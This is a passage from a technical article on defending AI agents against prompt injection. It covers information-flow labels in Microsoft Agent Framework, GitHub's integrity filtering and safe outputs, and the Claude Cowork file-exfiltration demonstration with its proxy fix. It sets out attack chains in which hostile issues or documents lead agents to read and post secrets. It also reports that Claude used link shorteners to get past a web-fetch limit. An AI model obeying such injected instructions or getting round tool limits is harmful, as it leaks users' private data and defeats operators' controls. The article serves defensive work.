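and the agent could answer him. There is no attacker in this example. Marco asked an ordinary question, and the agent might have answered it without realising that the figures were confidential. A rule that acts only on the lethal trifecta would miss this if the operator counted mail from colleagues as trusted.

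The same label also blocks a reply to Priya. She knows the sales figures, but she isn't allowed to read Marco's email, and the software can't determine whether the reply contains anything from it. In an inbox with mail from many people, the label would usually allow only Alex as a reader after the second email, and every later reply would need approval. An operator could avoid this by starting a new run for each email. The agent could then answer Priya and Marco using their own emails, and the sales figures wouldn't be in its context when it wrote to Marco.

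### A policy for chat messages

Microsoft published a complete sample policy for the tool that posts in Teams channels. It uses Rego, a language for writing access rules. The policy can call other tools that only read data, and it uses one to look up who belongs to the channel. It then works out which members are not allowed to read the message. In pseudocode, its decision is:

```
missing = channel members who may not read the message

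if the context is trusted:
    allow
else if missing has 0 people:
    allow
else if missing has 0 or more people:
    ask a person, and name the missing people
else:
    deny
```

When an agent in an untrusted context tries to post the announcement that two users may read, the policy allows the post if those two are the channel's only members. If the channel has a third member, the policy requires approval, and the request names that person. This gives the reviewer something more specific to consider than a general warning about private data.

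An attacker whose text had reached the model might still influence where the announcement went. The policy doesn't check whether the channel's identifier is trusted, so it would allow a post in any channel whose members are all permitted to read the announcement. The attacker could cause confusion this way but couldn't show the announcement to anyone without that permission.

The last two branches are less strict than they look. Any list has zero or more entries, so the policy always asks when it has found someone who isn't allowed to read the message, even if the channel has a hundred outsiders. It denies the post only if it can't produce the list, for example because the lookup of channel members failed. An operator who runs agents unattended would need to change "ask" to "deny", or deny posts to channels with guests from outside the company and ask about the rest.

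The sample may also prompt unnecessarily about public text. It expects a list of permitted readers, but Microsoft's example label marks data that anyone may read with the single word "public". Unless the policy engine converts this word into a list, the policy would treat every channel member as missing from the permitted readers. An operator can test this by posting a public message from an untrusted context.

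### Releasing private data from a trusted context

The rule that allows any post from a trusted context is robust declassification, as in FIDES. The policy treats the release as intended by the user because no outsider's text could have prompted it.

This lets people share their own information without confirming each time. For example, if Alex asks the agent to post a confidential plan in a project channel, the agent can do so even though the plan's label excludes some of the channel's members. If the agent had read a stranger's web page first, the policy would require Alex to confirm the post.

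A trusted context shows that no attacker influenced the model, but not that the user wanted this particular release. Suppose Alex asks the agent to post a launch date, and the model finds it in a trusted internal document that also lists unannounced prices. The model might mistakenly include the prices or choose a channel with a similar name. The sample policy would allow the post in either case, regardless of who belongs to the channel. Microsoft advises developers to assume that a model can do by mistake anything it can do at a user's request.

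The protection in the email example could disappear for the same reason. If the operator labelled mail from colleagues as trusted, and the mail tool used the same policy as the Teams tool, the context would still be trusted after the agent had read Priya's and Marco's emails. The policy would then let the agent send Marco the sales figures without comparing the readers.

An operator can narrow the policy by applying the reader check in trusted contexts too:

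```
if missing has 0 people:
    allow
else if the context is trusted and the user picked this channel:
    ask the user to confirm the text and the missing people
else:
    deny
```

To apply this rule, ordinary software would have to record the channel the user picked, for example from a menu, so that the model couldn't alter it. The user would see more prompts than under Microsoft's sample, but only when a message would reach someone new.

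### Agent Framework's issue-triage agent

Agent Framework uses simpler confidentiality labels than the Teams policy. Microsoft's documentation lists three levels: public, private and user identity (credentials and personal data). Combined data takes the highest level among its sources. These levels can't distinguish Priya's email from Marco's. Both would be private, so a mail tool that accepts private data could send the sales figures to Marco.

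The documentation follows an agent that sorts the issues in a GitHub repository. It has four tools:

| Tool | Label on the result | Restriction on running it |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | Untrusted; public or private, like the repository | None; the developer has named it as safe to run in an untrusted context |
| Read a file | Trusted, private | None |
| Post a comment | | Only if the context is public |
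| Write a file | | Only if the context is trusted |

An attacker posts an issue that looks like a bug report but also instructs the agent to publish a file of secrets. Microsoft turns off the feature that hides untrusted text in variables, so the main model reads the whole issue. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent reads the issue. The context becomes untrusted but is still public.
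2. The model follows the instruction and reads the secrets file. Agent Framework allows this because reading a local file sends nothing out. The context becomes private.
3. The model tries to post the secrets as a comment. The tool accepts only a public context, so Agent Framework refuses the call or asks a person.

If the issue had contained an instruction to alter a file instead, Agent Framework would have blocked the change immediately, because the context was already untrusted. Neither outcome depends on whether the model detects the attack.

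These restrictions would also stop much of the agent's ordinary work. It has read and write access to files so that it can quote relevant source code in its answers and fix obvious typos. But every file it reads is treated as private, so it can't post a comment after looking at the code, even if the code is already public. It also can't fix a typo that someone has reported, because the report is untrusted. In Microsoft's configuration a person can approve each of these calls, but an agent that needs approval for most answers saves little time.

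The operator can solve the quoting problem with more exact labels. Microsoft's tool for reading issues already checks whether the repository is public, and the tool for reading files could do something similar:

```
if the repository is public and this file is in its published version:
    confidentiality = public
else:
    confidentiality = private
```

The agent could then quote published code. A local file of secrets that was never published would still be private, and Agent Framework would still check every comment. Fixing the typo is harder, because the agent has to act on a stranger's text. The operator could, for example, allow a separate tool in an untrusted context that can only propose documentation changes for a person to review. The general file-writing tool would keep its restriction.

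### Settings that narrow the rule and settings that suspend it

An operator who finds that Agent Framework blocks too much can change several settings, but they differ in how much protection they leave:

| Setting | What changes | Does the check still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Label on each returned item | Public and private results from one tool get different labels | Yes |
| Confidentiality cap on a tool | The tool runs only up to a chosen level | Yes |
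| List of tools allowed after untrusted reading | Named tools can run in an untrusted context | The confidentiality cap does, but the integrity check doesn't |
| Approval on violation | A person can override a refusal | Yes, but the person decides |
| Trusted as the default for unlabelled results | Tools without labels no longer make the context untrusted | Not the integrity check, for untrusted data from those tools |
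| Dry run | Agent Framework tracks labels but blocks nothing | No |

Labeling individual items is the most precise way to narrow the rule. A tool can return a private customer record and a public product description as separate items with different labels. This helps only if the agent can use one without the other, because the context takes the more restrictive label once the model has read both. A developer can also declare one integrity label for everything a tool returns, but that label replaces the labels of the tool's inputs. If a developer declared a translation tool's output trusted, a stranger's text would become trusted when the agent translated it.

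Every tool that can send data out should have a confidentiality cap, including tools that seem only to fetch data. In one of Microsoft's examples, a tool makes a web request and labels the response untrusted. The tool has no cap, and the documentation doesn't mention a default, so private data could leave in the request. Capping the tool at public would prevent this.

The list of tools allowed in an untrusted context is meant for tools that fetch data, such as the one for reading issues. Adding the file-writing tool would remove the restriction that keeps strangers from directing it. It isn't clear what happens to unlisted tools. According to the documentation, the list names the tools that may run in an untrusted context, which suggests that others may not. But in Microsoft's walkthrough, the agent reads the secrets file after reading the hostile issue, using a tool that isn't listed. Developers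 should test this, since an agent could do far less work in an untrusted context if all unlisted tools were blocked.

Asking for approval can be a reasonable compromise when someone is watching the agent. The prompt shows the tool and the label that caused the refusal, but Microsoft acknowledges that it gives little further explanation. A person who sees that a comment is "private" because of an earlier file still has to work out whether the comment contains anything from that file.

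Microsoft suggests adding labels to an existing agent, using a dry run to log what the policies would have blocked, and turning on enforcement when the number of false alarms is acceptable. Until then, a successful attack can still send data out, so an operator can more safely test for false alarms on a copy of the agent with invented data.

### Results without a label

When Microsoft launched the feature in May, Agent Framework treated results from tools that developers forgot to label as trusted and public, according to the launch post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). In the post, Microsoft asked whether a stricter default would be better. The current documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as secure by default, meaning that a forgotten label leads to unnecessary blocks rather than missed ones.

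This is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. Suppose a developer gives the triage agent a tool that looks up customer records and forgets the label. After a lookup, the context is untrusted, so the agent can't write files. But the context is still public, so the agent can post a customer's address in a comment:

| Source without a label | Writing a file afterwards | Posting a comment afterwards |
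|---|---|---|
| Public web page | Refused | Allowed, and harmless |
| Customer records | Refused | Allowed, and leaks private data |

An attacker could exploit this by writing an issue that asks for the record. Agent Framework hides untrusted results from the main model by default, which would make the attack harder. But the label would still be wrong, so the confidentiality check would still treat the record as public.

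The gap could also affect a tool whose developer made no mistakes. GitHub's server leaves out the label when it can't determine whether a repository is private. A client that handled missing labels as Agent Framework does by default would then treat a private file as public, so one failed lookup could make a leak possible.

The operator can prevent this by changing the default confidentiality to private. Calling any tool without a label would then stop the agent from posting publicly for the rest of the run. This would block some posts needlessly, for example after an unlabelled web search, but the developer would quickly notice the missing label and could correct it. With the existing default, the missing label would go unnoticed until someone found private data in a public comment.

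### Labels that last for the rest of the run

Microsoft also acknowledges label creep in its documentation. After the main model reads an untrusted issue, the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue. If the triage agent works through twenty issues in one run, reading the first prevents it from writing files while it handles the other nineteen. Reading a private file for one issue likewise prevents it from posting public comments on later issues.

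Hiding untrusted text in variables avoids the first problem as long as the model doesn't open them. It doesn't solve the second, because Agent Framework automatically hides untrusted results but not private ones. Microsoft describes extending this hiding to confidential data as a future improvement. For now, the simplest solution is to start a new run for each issue, which also keeps a hostile issue from affecting the agent's work on the others.

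Microsoft is considering labels that apply to individual messages, or that relax when the software shortens the context. Many agents shorten a long context by replacing older messages with a summary, which may still contain private facts or a stranger's instruction. The summary would therefore have to inherit the labels of everything that went into it, and the context label could relax only when the software dropped a message without summarising it.

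### Changes up to November 2026

The label features in Agent Framework are still experimental, and the documentation describes them as available only in Python. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Microsoft's announcements, lists frequent fixes during the autumn. Several were for cases where the software could have acted without the right label.

Version 1.20, from 2 October, ensured that tools an agent discovers on an MCP server during a run get their labels before the agent can call them. Version 1.25, from November, made Agent Framework block a call if the tool's policy is invalid and wait for the policy to approve a call before inserting hidden data into it.

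Version 1.26, released on 13 November, changed how Agent Framework handles saved conversations. When an agent resumes a conversation, the software loads the old messages back into the context. If their labels were lost, untrusted text could be treated as trusted. Agent Framework now treats messages of unknown origin cautiously, and refuses to continue if the saved history has changed or is incomplete in ways that affect its labels. Another experimental setting in this version lets developers label messages that other components add to the context, such as stored memories.

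Agent Framework addresses one gap in its label checks only with a warning. The gap involves CodeAct, a method in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools. Releasebot reports that since version 1.21, the software has warned developers when tools used this way can't support the checks. The warning is a reason for developers who rely on those checks not to use CodeAct with private data.

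## GitHub's filter on what a workflow agent may read

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the service in the GitLost demonstration, can remove a stranger's issue before the model reads it, which GitHub calls integrity filtering. Copilot CLI and Agent Framework, by contrast, can restrict what an agent does for the rest of the run after it reads such an issue. Integrity filtering gives each issue, comment, pull request and commit a level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. The operator sets a minimum level for the workflow, and a gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below it.

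The filter relies on the author's role in the project, which an attacker can't change by rewording an issue. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that filters based on content get harder to configure over time because attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across fields or surround them with harmless text. In GitLost, one added word got past a safeguard of that kind.

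### The five levels

GitHub defines these levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Items at this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests on public repositories that don't come from a fork; everything in private repositories; items by recognised bots |
| Unapproved | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
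| None | Items by people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items by authors the operator has blocked |

A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, which outsiders normally use to propose changes. The operator can set the minimum to any level except `blocked`. A minimum of `approved` lets through approved and merged items, while `none` lets through everything except items by blocked authors. If the operator doesn't set a minimum, public repositories default to `approved`.

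GitHub Next recommends merged for agents that review or restructure code, and approved for agents that update documentation. For agents that sort incoming issues, it suggests unapproved.

A high level does not prove that the text is safe. A maintainer may merge a long document without noticing a hostile line in it, and the document then has the highest level. Recognised bots can also pass on other people's words. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating software packages, opens pull requests that quote release notes written by the packages' developers.

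### The rules for reading and writing

Integrity filtering is built on decentralised information-flow control, a model in which data can carry many separate tags instead of one position on a fixed scale. Every agent and every resource has a set of secrecy tags, which record where private data came from, and a set of integrity tags, which record how far it can be trusted. If S and I are these two sets, a is the agent and r is the resource, then the agent may read when

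S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(r) ⊇ I(a)

and may write when

S(r) ⊇ S(a) and I(r) ⊆ I(a)

The five levels fit this scheme if each level includes the tags of the levels below it. An approved issue then has every tag needed to meet a minimum level of "unapproved", but an unapproved issue lacks a tag needed for "approved".

The secrecy rules would have stopped GitLost. A file in a private repository has a tag for that repository, and an agent without the tag can't read the file. An agent with the tag can read it but can't comment on a public issue, because the issue doesn't have the tag. But when GitHub Next published its post, the software tracked secrecy tags without enforcing these rules.

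The agent's minimum integrity level stays the same throughout the run. FIDES and Agent Framework lower the context's integrity whenever the model reads something untrusted, so they must handle label creep. GitHub's agent can read a hundred issues without losing any permissions, because the gateway has already removed the untrusted ones.

But the agent can't use the issues that GitHub's filter removes at all. FIDES would store a stranger's issue in a variable, and a quarantined model could still answer a question about it. An agent behind GitHub's filter that checks whether someone has already reported a bug could wrongly conclude that nobody has if the earlier report came from a stranger.

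GitHub splits the filter into guards and a reference monitor. Each guard handles one data source and assigns the tags. The guard for GitHub data, for example, tags a collaborator's review comment as approved. The reference monitor then compares the tags with the agent's and allows, denies or filters the result. It treats the tags as arbitrary strings, so GitHub could add a guard for Jira without changing the monitor. This makes the monitor easier to check, but the monitor can't correct a guard's mistake. If a guard tags a stranger's comment as approved, the agent will receive it.

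### One issue's way through the filter

Suppose Lena, who once had a small patch accepted, reports a bug in a public repository. A workflow there drafts fixes for reported bugs, and its minimum is approved. The gateway works out the level of her issue as follows:

```
base = level from author's role, merge status and repository visibility

if the author is blocked:                level = blocked
else if the issue has a refusal label:   level = none
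else if the author is trusted:           level = max(base, approved)
else if the issue has an approval label: level = max(base, approved)
else:                                    level = base

if level is below the minimum: remove the issue and log it
```

The labels here are the ordinary coloured tags that maintainers attach to issues on GitHub. The operator decides which of them count as approval or refusal. Lena is a past contributor, so the base level is unapproved, and the result depends on what the maintainers have done:

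| Maintainers' settings | Level of Lena's issue | Does the agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unapproved | No |
| Lena is on the trusted list | Approved | Yes |
| The issue has an approval label | Approved | Yes |
| The issue has both an approval and a refusal label | None | No |
| Lena is blocked, and the issue has an approval label | Blocked | No |

The approval label is an endorsement in the sense used in information-flow research. A maintainer reads the issue, decides it is safe and attaches the label. The agent can then read that issue, but the minimum still applies to everyone else's issues and to Lena's later posts.

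A refusal label lowers an issue to the level "none", so it keeps the issue from a workflow only if the workflow's minimum level is higher than that. If the minimum is "none", the operator has to block the issue's author to stop the workflow from reading it.

If the operator turns the feature on, maintainers can also endorse an item with an emoji reaction. By default, a thumbs-up or heart raises the item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". Disapproval overrides endorsement. Only reactions from people at or above a chosen level, normally "approved", count. Reactions can also endorse a single comment in a long thread.

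The documented rule for labels has no such condition. Under GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, an approval label promotes an item no matter who attached the label. Outsiders can't normally attach labels, but another agent might. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends that a triage agent called Repo Assist label incoming issues before agents that change code act on them. If Repo Assist could attach the approval label, instructions in a hostile issue might cause it to do so, and the issue's text would then reach the more powerful agent. An operator should therefore ensure that only people can attach this label.

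The order of evaluation also has no step that checks for edits. An author can normally change the text of their own issue, so Lena could get a harmless report approved and then add instructions to it. A careful maintainer would look for edits shortly before the workflow runs, or copy the useful part of the report into a new issue.

### Letting in one item or many

A maintainer who wants the agent to read Lena's issue has several options, which differ in how much else they let in:

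| Change | What else the agent may now read |
|---|---|
| Attach an approval label | Nothing, unless someone edits the issue |
| Put Lena on the trusted list | Everything else Lena writes |
| Lower the minimum to unapproved | Items by all past and first-time contributors |
| Lower the minimum to none | Items by anyone who isn't blocked |

The first two changes narrow the rule, and the gateway still checks every item against the same minimum. Lowering the minimum is sensible when the workflow is meant to read outsiders' reports. It is a poor way to let in one report, because an agent that drafts code changes would then read text from people no maintainer has considered.

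Some workflows run setup steps before the agent starts. A step might use GitHub's command-line program to download all open issues into a file for the agent. When the operator has set a minimum, GitHub sends these requests through a proxy that filters the returned data too. The operator can turn the proxy off if a setup step needs unfiltered data.

According to GitHub, turning off the proxy affects only the setup steps, because the gateway still filters the agent's own requests. But if a setup step saves a stranger's issue in a file and the agent opens the file, the text reaches the model without passing through the gateway. An operator who turns off the proxy should make sure that setup steps leave no outside text where the agent can read it.

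The proxy also applies fewer rules than the gateway. It enforces the minimum level and the repository limits, but ignores the blocked and trusted lists and both kinds of label. A setup step would therefore miss Lena's issue even after a maintainer had approved it. It could also download an issue by a collaborator the operator had blocked, because the collaborator's base level is still approved.

According to GitHub's documentation, the compiler adds the proxy when the operator has configured a minimum, but a public repository's automatic minimum takes effect only at runtime. A workflow that relies on the automatic minimum may therefore have no proxy. The operator can ensure that the compiler adds one by writing the minimum into the workflow file.

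### The log of removed items

The gateway logs every item it removes, along with the tool that requested it, the item's author, the author's role and the reason for removal. A maintainer can list the runs in which the filter removed something. GitHub Next suggests setting the minimum to "approved" at first, then reviewing the log and adjusting it.

GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (1 April 2026) shows what such a log can look like. Over seven days, the filter removed items 439 times across 13 workflow runs. Requests to list issues accounted for 341 of these removals. In every case, the item's integrity level was `none` or `unapproved`, and the workflow required `approved`. Two triage workflows accounted for 315 removals, or 72%.

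These numbers don't measure how many attacks the filter stopped, because the log records an author's role and not whether the text was hostile. They may also include the same issue many times, since each run can request the full list again. They do suggest that the minimum was wrong for the two triage workflows, which were supposed to sort the kind of issues the filter removed.

For a triage agent, GitHub's guide recommends setting the filter's minimum to `unapproved`. According to the guide, Repo Assist reads all incoming content, including content from untrusted users, but at that minimum the filter still removes issues from people with no history in the project, who file many bug reports. An operator who wants the agent to read all bug reports needs to set the minimum to `none`, and should then limit the agent to harmless actions such as adding a few kinds of label.

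The log is most useful if the maintainer opens some of the removed items before changing the filter. If most of the useful items come from two contractors, the maintainer can add those contractors to the trusted list. If only an occasional report matters, an approval label is enough.

Operators also need to know which rule removed an item. A bug report for GitHub's gateway describes a notice that recommended lowering the minimum even when the gateway had withheld an item to protect private data. Following this advice would have let in more text from strangers without releasing the item. The developers had written a fix by the time the bug report was updated.

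### Safe outputs

Integrity filtering controls what the agent reads. A second mechanism, safe outputs, controls what it writes. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to abuse the channels it has, so the agent gets no permission to write to GitHub. A write goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks to post a comment, open a pull request or make some other change.
2. A separate server checks the format of the request and saves it in a file without carrying it out.
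3. After the agent has finished, another job reads the file. It rejects any type of change that the operator hasn't allowed, and any beyond a set number, such as three pull requests per run.
4. The job removes suspicious web addresses, passwords and similar patterns from the text.
5. It carries out the remaining requests with its own credential, which the agent never has.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also restricts where an agent can make changes. By default, a comment goes to the issue that started the workflow, and the agent can choose another target only if the operator allows it. The operator can preview the agent's requests without carrying them out.

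These checks limit the damage from an injection. A hostile issue can't make a triage agent merge code if the operator has allowed only labels, and it can't make the agent post a thousand comments if the limit is one. But none of the checks compares what the agent writes with what it has read, so they let the GitLost comment through. The specification states that an agent may still write plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

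### Private data and the change in July 2026

GitHub Next acknowledged that integrity filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories without enforced secrecy rules. GitHub has since added some enforcement. On 12 July 2026, six days after Noma published GitLost, developers merged a change, recorded in GitHub's *feat* (2026), that lets operators opt out of two protections already defined in version 1.15.0 of the gateway specification. One overrides the workflow's repository settings at runtime and, as its name suggests, limits the agent to public repositories. The other checks the visibility of the place an agent is writing to. GitHub's *gh aw mcpg*, the gateway's introductory file, describes policies that restrict both what agents can read and where they can write.

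The Next Web reported that Noma's researchers had said GitLost could not be fixed in code. That may be true of the injection, but a rule against moving private data to a public page doesn't depend on the model resisting the injected text. If the two protections work as described, either one would have stopped the attack.

The operator can use the setting "allow" to turn off both protections for every tool server, or list particular servers to exempt only those from the destination check. Listing servers leaves the other protection on. In strict mode, which GitHub describes as the default, the compiler accepts a list but rejects "allow".

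Even the list is broad, because it names servers rather than data. To let an agent publish release notes from one private repository, an operator would have to exempt a whole server from the destination check, which would also exempt other private data the agent sends through that server. A narrower rule would name the repository and the file, and still check every write.

The new protections also divide repositories only into public and private, so they may not stop an agent from copying a personnel record into another private repository that every engineer can read. Secrecy tags for individual repositories could support a rule against this, but the opt-out and its documentation cover only flows from private to public. Rojas reports that when Agentic Workflows left preview in October, GitHub added enclaves designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

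### Private repositories and compromised maintainers

Private repositories have no automatic minimum. Setting the minimum to "approved" would filter out little, because the guard already treats everything in a private repository as approved. If an employee pasted a customer's email into a private issue, the agent would therefore receive it as approved content, whereas the labels from GitHub's MCP server would mark it as untrusted.

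The lack of a minimum matters more when a workflow in a private repository also reads public ones, which it can do by default. An outsider's issue in one of those public repositories could reach an agent that works with private code. A refusal label would not keep the issue out, because a workflow without a minimum reads items at every level except `blocked`. An operator can prevent this by setting the minimum to `approved` or by limiting the workflow to its own repository.

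The filter also trusts maintainers completely. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter treats the attacker's comments as approved, and the attacker can endorse other people's text with labels and reactions. Once someone notices, the organisation can block the account across all its workflows through a shared variable. GitHub Next relies on the firewall, the sandbox and safe outputs to limit the damage until then.

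### Settings that would have stopped GitLost

An operator could have broken the GitLost chain with settings for the agent's repositories or its credential. The minimum level is less dependable:

| Setting | Would it have stopped the leak? |
|---|---|
| Repository scope: current repository or public repositories only | Yes |
| Repository scope: everything the organisation owns | No |
| Token that can't read other private repositories | Yes |
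| Read-only token for all repositories | No |
| Minimum of approved | Only if an outsider wrote the issue and the agent fetched it through a filtered tool |
| Minimum of none | No |
| Limit of one comment per run | No |

Repository scope restricts which repositories the agent's GitHub tools can reach. By default, they can reach every repository that the token can read. The setting "current" would have made the request for the private file fail, whatever the issue said. A pattern covering the whole organisation would still have included the private repository.

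Limiting the token's scope has the same effect at an earlier point. GitHub explains that the operator can limit the extra token to selected repositories. GitLost showed that making the token read-only isn't enough. Operators should also search their stored secrets for a token named GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN. Agentic Workflows uses it automatically, so a workflow can have wide access even if its own file doesn't mention the token.

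With the minimum set to "approved", the filter would remove a stranger's issue when the agent fetches it through GitHub's tools, but it would let through an issue written from a member's account. GitHub describes the filter as acting on the results of tool calls, so it may not cover an issue whose text the workflow inserts directly into the agent's instructions. A minimum of "unapproved" would be weaker, since anyone who had once contributed a small correction could start the attack.

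The minimum also conflicts with the purpose of a workflow that answers the public, because an agent can't answer issues it never receives. For such a workflow, the operator could accept everyone's text and remove the private data instead:

```
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: none
```

If this agent runs in a public repository and setup copies in no private files, it could still follow a hostile instruction and post a foolish comment. But its GitHub tools would not let it read private repositories and quote from them.

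## Claude Cowork and a leak through an approved domain

GitHub's gateway checks each issue before an agent reads it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, relies mainly on a boundary around the agent's environment, which limits the files the agent can reach and where its code can connect. These limits don't change with what the agent reads. In January 2026, security researchers got private files past the boundary through an address that Cowork was supposed to allow.

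### The virtual machine

Cowork works on the user's desktop, but the code Claude writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, files and running programs. Anthropic chose this design because most Cowork users aren't programmers and often can't judge a shell command before approving it, as a developer usually can. The limits on that code therefore can't depend on the user's approval.

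The user selects a folder, and Cowork makes it available inside the virtual machine along with a settings folder. Code in the virtual machine can't access anything else on the computer. Cowork can allow reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deletion. A shortcut in the folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the shortcut to its real location before checking whether to allow access.

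Passwords and keys stay in the computer's own credential store. For each session, the virtual machine gets a separate token that has fewer rights than the user's login and can be revoked without affecting that login. Outgoing connections pass through a proxy with a list of permitted domains. Willison (2026) explains that the default list helps protect users against injections that steal data.

These limits restrict the agent's private data to one folder and its external channel to the listed domains. They don't keep out untrusted content, since the user can put any document in the folder.

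The virtual machine also doesn't contain the whole agent. The agent loop originally ran inside it, but Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and connections available to the code Claude runs. Tool servers installed on the user's computer now also run outside the virtual machine. If a user installs one that can send mail, the agent gains a channel that the virtual machine's domain list doesn't cover.

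Isolation prevents companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine for signs of attack. Administrators can export an event log afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as watching a run live.

### How the files left

Two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In it, a user connected a folder of confidential property files, then added a document from the internet that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an analysis of the files, Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded one of the files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork did not ask for approval at any point.

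The upload went through Anthropic's API, which programs use to call its models. Cowork needs the API to run, so the API's domain was on the approved list. But the API also stores files for anyone with an account, and the hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's account. The proxy checked the domain and let the request through.

A check on the destination alone could not have caught this theft, because Cowork's ordinary requests went to the same domain. Only the key inside the request determined whose account received the file. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams compares a message's permitted readers with the people who would receive it, but Cowork's proxy had no record of who was allowed to read the file or who would receive it.

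PromptArmor ran the demonstration with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, a hostile guide for connecting software led Claude Opus 4.5 to send customer records out by the same route, although it was known to resist injections better. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in the Claude chat application before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

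Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect people who aren't programmers to recognise such actions. Even an attentive user would have had to open the details of a command to find the upload. After the disclosure, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

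### A more exact check on the same domain

Anthropic could not take its own API off the list, so it made the condition for using it stricter. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to the API and passes only those that carry the machine's own session token. With this repair, the rule for outgoing requests is roughly:

```
if the domain is not on the list:
    block
else if the domain is Anthropic's API
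        and the request lacks this machine's session token:
    block
else:
    allow
```

Only the middle condition is new. It changes the result for one kind of request:

| Request from the virtual machine | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, with the machine's own token | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anthropic's API, with an attacker's key | Allowed | Blocked |
| Another domain on the list | Allowed | Allowed |
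| A domain not on the list | Blocked | Blocked |

The domain stays open, and the extra condition doesn't block any of Cowork's normal traffic, because Cowork has no reason to use a stranger's key. Most of the exceptions discussed so far relax a rule to let more harmless work through, but this condition tightens a rule that was too loose and closes a leak.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, where it can compare the key in a request with the token that this machine received. Anthropic's servers can't do this check, because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's, and the attacker's key was valid. The proxy must also be able to read the request, because web traffic is normally encrypted and a proxy that only passes it along can identify the domain but not the key.

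The new proxy also blocks certain request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Otherwise, instead of uploading data directly, an attacker might have asked the server to make a connection on the agent's behalf.

The repair doesn't track content. If a hidden instruction makes Claude upload a file with the machine's own token, the file should end up in the user's account, where the attacker can't read it. But the instruction could still make Claude alter files in the folder. The token check also applies only to Anthropic's API, so any other permitted domain that accepts uploads needs its own check.

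An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine's operating system might be able to bypass a proxy running inside the machine. Anthropic enforces two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms from outside that operating system, so they would survive such a takeover. Anthropic also notes that the established software isolating its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was the domain-list proxy it had built itself.

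### What a permitted domain allows

Anthropic had thought of the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. After the leak, it proposed treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, because an attacker can use every function reachable through an approved domain. By allowing its API for model calls, Anthropic had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies connecting agents to tools that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action it offers. One connection to a ticket system, for example, may let an agent search and change tickets, send messages to outsiders and administer the whole service. An update may also give a read-only connector the ability to write data. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until someone responsible for the connector has reviewed them.

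A listed domain can change in the same way. After the operator approves it, whoever runs the service can add file sharing or public comments under that name without the list changing. Reviewing a list therefore means checking whether each domain could let someone other than the user receive data.

Some services can also forward requests elsewhere, as the shared package service did for OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A link shortener redirects each visitor to another address, so permitting one can in effect permit every address it redirects to, unless the tool also checks where the link leads.

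An operator can often narrow an allowlist entry instead of removing it. If an agent needs a code-hosting site only to download published packages, the proxy could allow downloads and block uploads. If the agent has to upload results, the proxy could require the company's own account, as Cowork's proxy now does. Both rules need a proxy that can read requests, and someone has to update the rules when the service changes. A download address can still carry a little data, but an attacker would usually need access to the site's logs to read it.

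OpenAI also cautions against relying on a safeguard that covers only one outgoing channel. In its example, an agent reads customers' cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each message. The approval limits what the agent can send as a reply, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them through another permitted channel.

### Approval prompts

Anthropic built these boundaries partly because its earlier safeguard, asking the user for approval, had worked poorly in Claude Code. The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. More importantly, Anthropic observed that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, which it calls approval fatigue. The controlled study that Willison cites is stronger evidence, because few testers refused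 a plainly dangerous command.

Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some of them may be supervising the run as a whole instead of each step. This works only if the user notices when the agent goes wrong, which becomes harder as the agent writes longer commands or works alongside other agents. Supervising this way is also a poor defence against data theft, since an upload may finish before anyone reacts.

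Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code to reduce the number of permission prompts. Inside it, the agent can read files and write in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access by default. Prompts fell by 84%, which suggests that a fixed boundary could handle most of the actions that had triggered them. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops or show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

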